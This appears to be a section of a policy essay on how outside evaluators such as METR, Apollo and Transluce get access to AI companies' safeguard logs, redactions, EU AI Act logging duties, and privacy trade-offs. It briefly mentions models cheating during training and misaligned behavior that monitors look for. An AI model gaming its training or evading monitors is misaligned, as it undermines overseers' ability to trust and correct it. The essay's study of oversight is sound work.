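METR's arrangement with Anthropic covers how safeguards work in practice, so METR should be able to learn which classifiers ran and how often they flagged messages. But the arrangement excludes customer data, and a classifier's log of real conversations is full of it. If Anthropic applies the exclusion strictly, METR can count the flags on the public's messages but can't read the messages to check whether the flags were right.

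In a later assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than the one it described in October. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

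Redactions don't always matter this much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models, including their raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers can tell the two cases apart only because METR had the right to say whether the missing material was important.

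### Four assessors at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each organization's terms, which are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
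|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, similar to the company's risk assessors | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
| Redactions | Set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
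| Other limits | No customer data, and architecture only in exceptional cases | No use of staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms the content or Apollo establishes it independently | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may disclose | The access it received | How the limits affected its conclusions | What it requested and what OpenAI refused |

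*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of what each assessor will examine. METR will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results, and will receive the run's monitoring records. Apollo will see monitoring systems and the behavior they flagged. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

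Some safeguard records are included, because a monitor is a safeguard. But OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", so the classifiers that screen the public's conversations are outside that focus. An assessor at OpenAI this winter could learn whether a monitor caught a model cheating in training, but probably not what happened after a classifier flagged a teenager's messages.

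OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of that. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint but welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it. Transluce will also give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on findings the public can't read, but outsiders won't easily know whether it does.

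### What European law requires

All these arrangements are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act does require logging, but only for *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lives. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and check how it is operating. Providers and the organizations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and providers must show them to a competent authority that gives a reason for asking.

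The EU has postponed these duties. For the uses listed in the Act, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI that forms part of products such as machinery or medical devices, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

The Act lists required log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, a provider could argue that it had complied without recording any classifier's score, threshold or enforcement. A regulator could answer that nobody can identify risks from such a log, and the Act doesn't settle the argument. The shop's support assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

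A separate part of the Act covers *general-purpose models*, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model to investigate risks on a European scale, or to check compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through the developer interface or other technical means, including the source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

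Access through the developer interface alone would mostly show the Commission the model's answers. The Commission could ask for more. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't require them to record each safeguard's decision on each request, so the Commission may have no such records to inspect.

The Act also does not require a company to host evaluators in its offices. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence, according to EconoTimes.

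### What access costs

Telling outsiders which safeguard stopped an attempt can help an attacker decide what to change next. This is a good reason not to publish component traces, but a weak reason to withhold them from evaluators, who can review nonpublic material under contract. Complete secrecy also hides a company's mistakes, as it would have with the invisible safeguard that Anthropic withdrew in June.

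Evaluators who hold secrets become targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public AI models and run up charges on it. Two months after the theft, METR saw attackers probing its systems and trying but failing to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

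Evaluation also takes time and money. In an earlier review for Anthropic, the biosecurity group SecureBio received 110 pages of additional material and asked more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, though it thinks the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or a government. An evaluator that depends on the company's fees has a reason to be lenient. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace.

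#### Privacy in both directions

The conversations a classifier flags tend to be the ones people would least like a stranger to read. Someone has to read them to tell a real threat from a novelist's draft, and a user who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may never have imagined that an outside auditor would see the conversation. Business customers also have secrets, such as contracts and unreleased code. The longer a company stores these conversations, the more of them a single theft can expose.

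Evaluators also have secrets to protect from the company. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests of Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the prompts for 30 days. If the hidden questions reached a training set, later models could score well by having seen them, and the test would no longer be useful. This could happen even if Anthropic didn't plan it, since stored prompts can leak by accident.

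But a company that deletes prompts can't use them to investigate an attack. An attack spread over several days may look harmless until somebody reads all the messages together. Storing prompts for 30 days can therefore help an investigator, but it can also drive away an independent tester.

One solution is to exempt evaluators' prompts from normal data retention. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), one company offered to retain none of an evaluator's prompts, on request and where feasible. Deleting everything immediately would also destroy the component records, so the company would first have to send the evaluator both the trace and the answer, which the evaluator could then store.

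### Ways to share less than everything

A company can remove the messages from its traces and share only the verdicts. Suppose one month's records list 2,000 flags, 1,200 of them followed by a block, and 50,000 answers that the output classifier never checked. An evaluator can see that the system acted on 60% of the flags and had a large gap in coverage, but can't tell whether any of the flags were correct without the messages.

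To estimate how many of the 2,000 flags are correct, an inspector could read a random 100 of the flagged conversations at the company's offices and take no copies away. If 30 of those flags are correct, the share for all 2,000 is probably between about 21% and 39%. That is precise enough to show that most flags are false alarms, and the other 1,900 conversations remain private.

Sampling is much worse at finding harms that the classifier missed. If the inspector reads 300 random unflagged conversations and finds nothing harmful, the rate of harm among unflagged conversations is probably below 1%. A service with a million unflagged conversations could still have up to 10,000 harmful ones.

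Evaluators can study misses more efficiently by sending their own attacks and asking for the full traces of only those requests. They already know which requests are harmful, and no customer's privacy is at stake. These traces would be enough for most experiments that compare guards or switch them off, and a company could offer them to far more evaluators than it could host in its offices. However, the company might recognize the tester's account and treat it differently. Invented attacks also may not resemble what happens to a real person over months of conversation, so studying a case like Adam Raine's requires reading the real record.

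Delaying publication reduces the risk from attackers, because a company can repair a safeguard before explaining how it failed. The delay has to be short, however, since these systems change quickly. Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 several times in the two months after its release, so a report published six months late would have described a system that no longer existed.

The public can't check the conclusions of private inspections. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects that research on losing control of AI has no settled methods, so auditors have no agreed standard to apply, and that nobody can develop one from opaque judgments. Her objection is strong for broad verdicts such as "the risk is low", on which two experts could disagree after reading the same evidence.

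It is weaker for many questions about safeguards. Whether a block came before the user received the text depends on two recorded times, so two competent inspectors should give the same answer. A company could let an evaluator publish counts of flags, blocks, late blocks and unchecked requests, which contain no customer's words and give an attacker little help.
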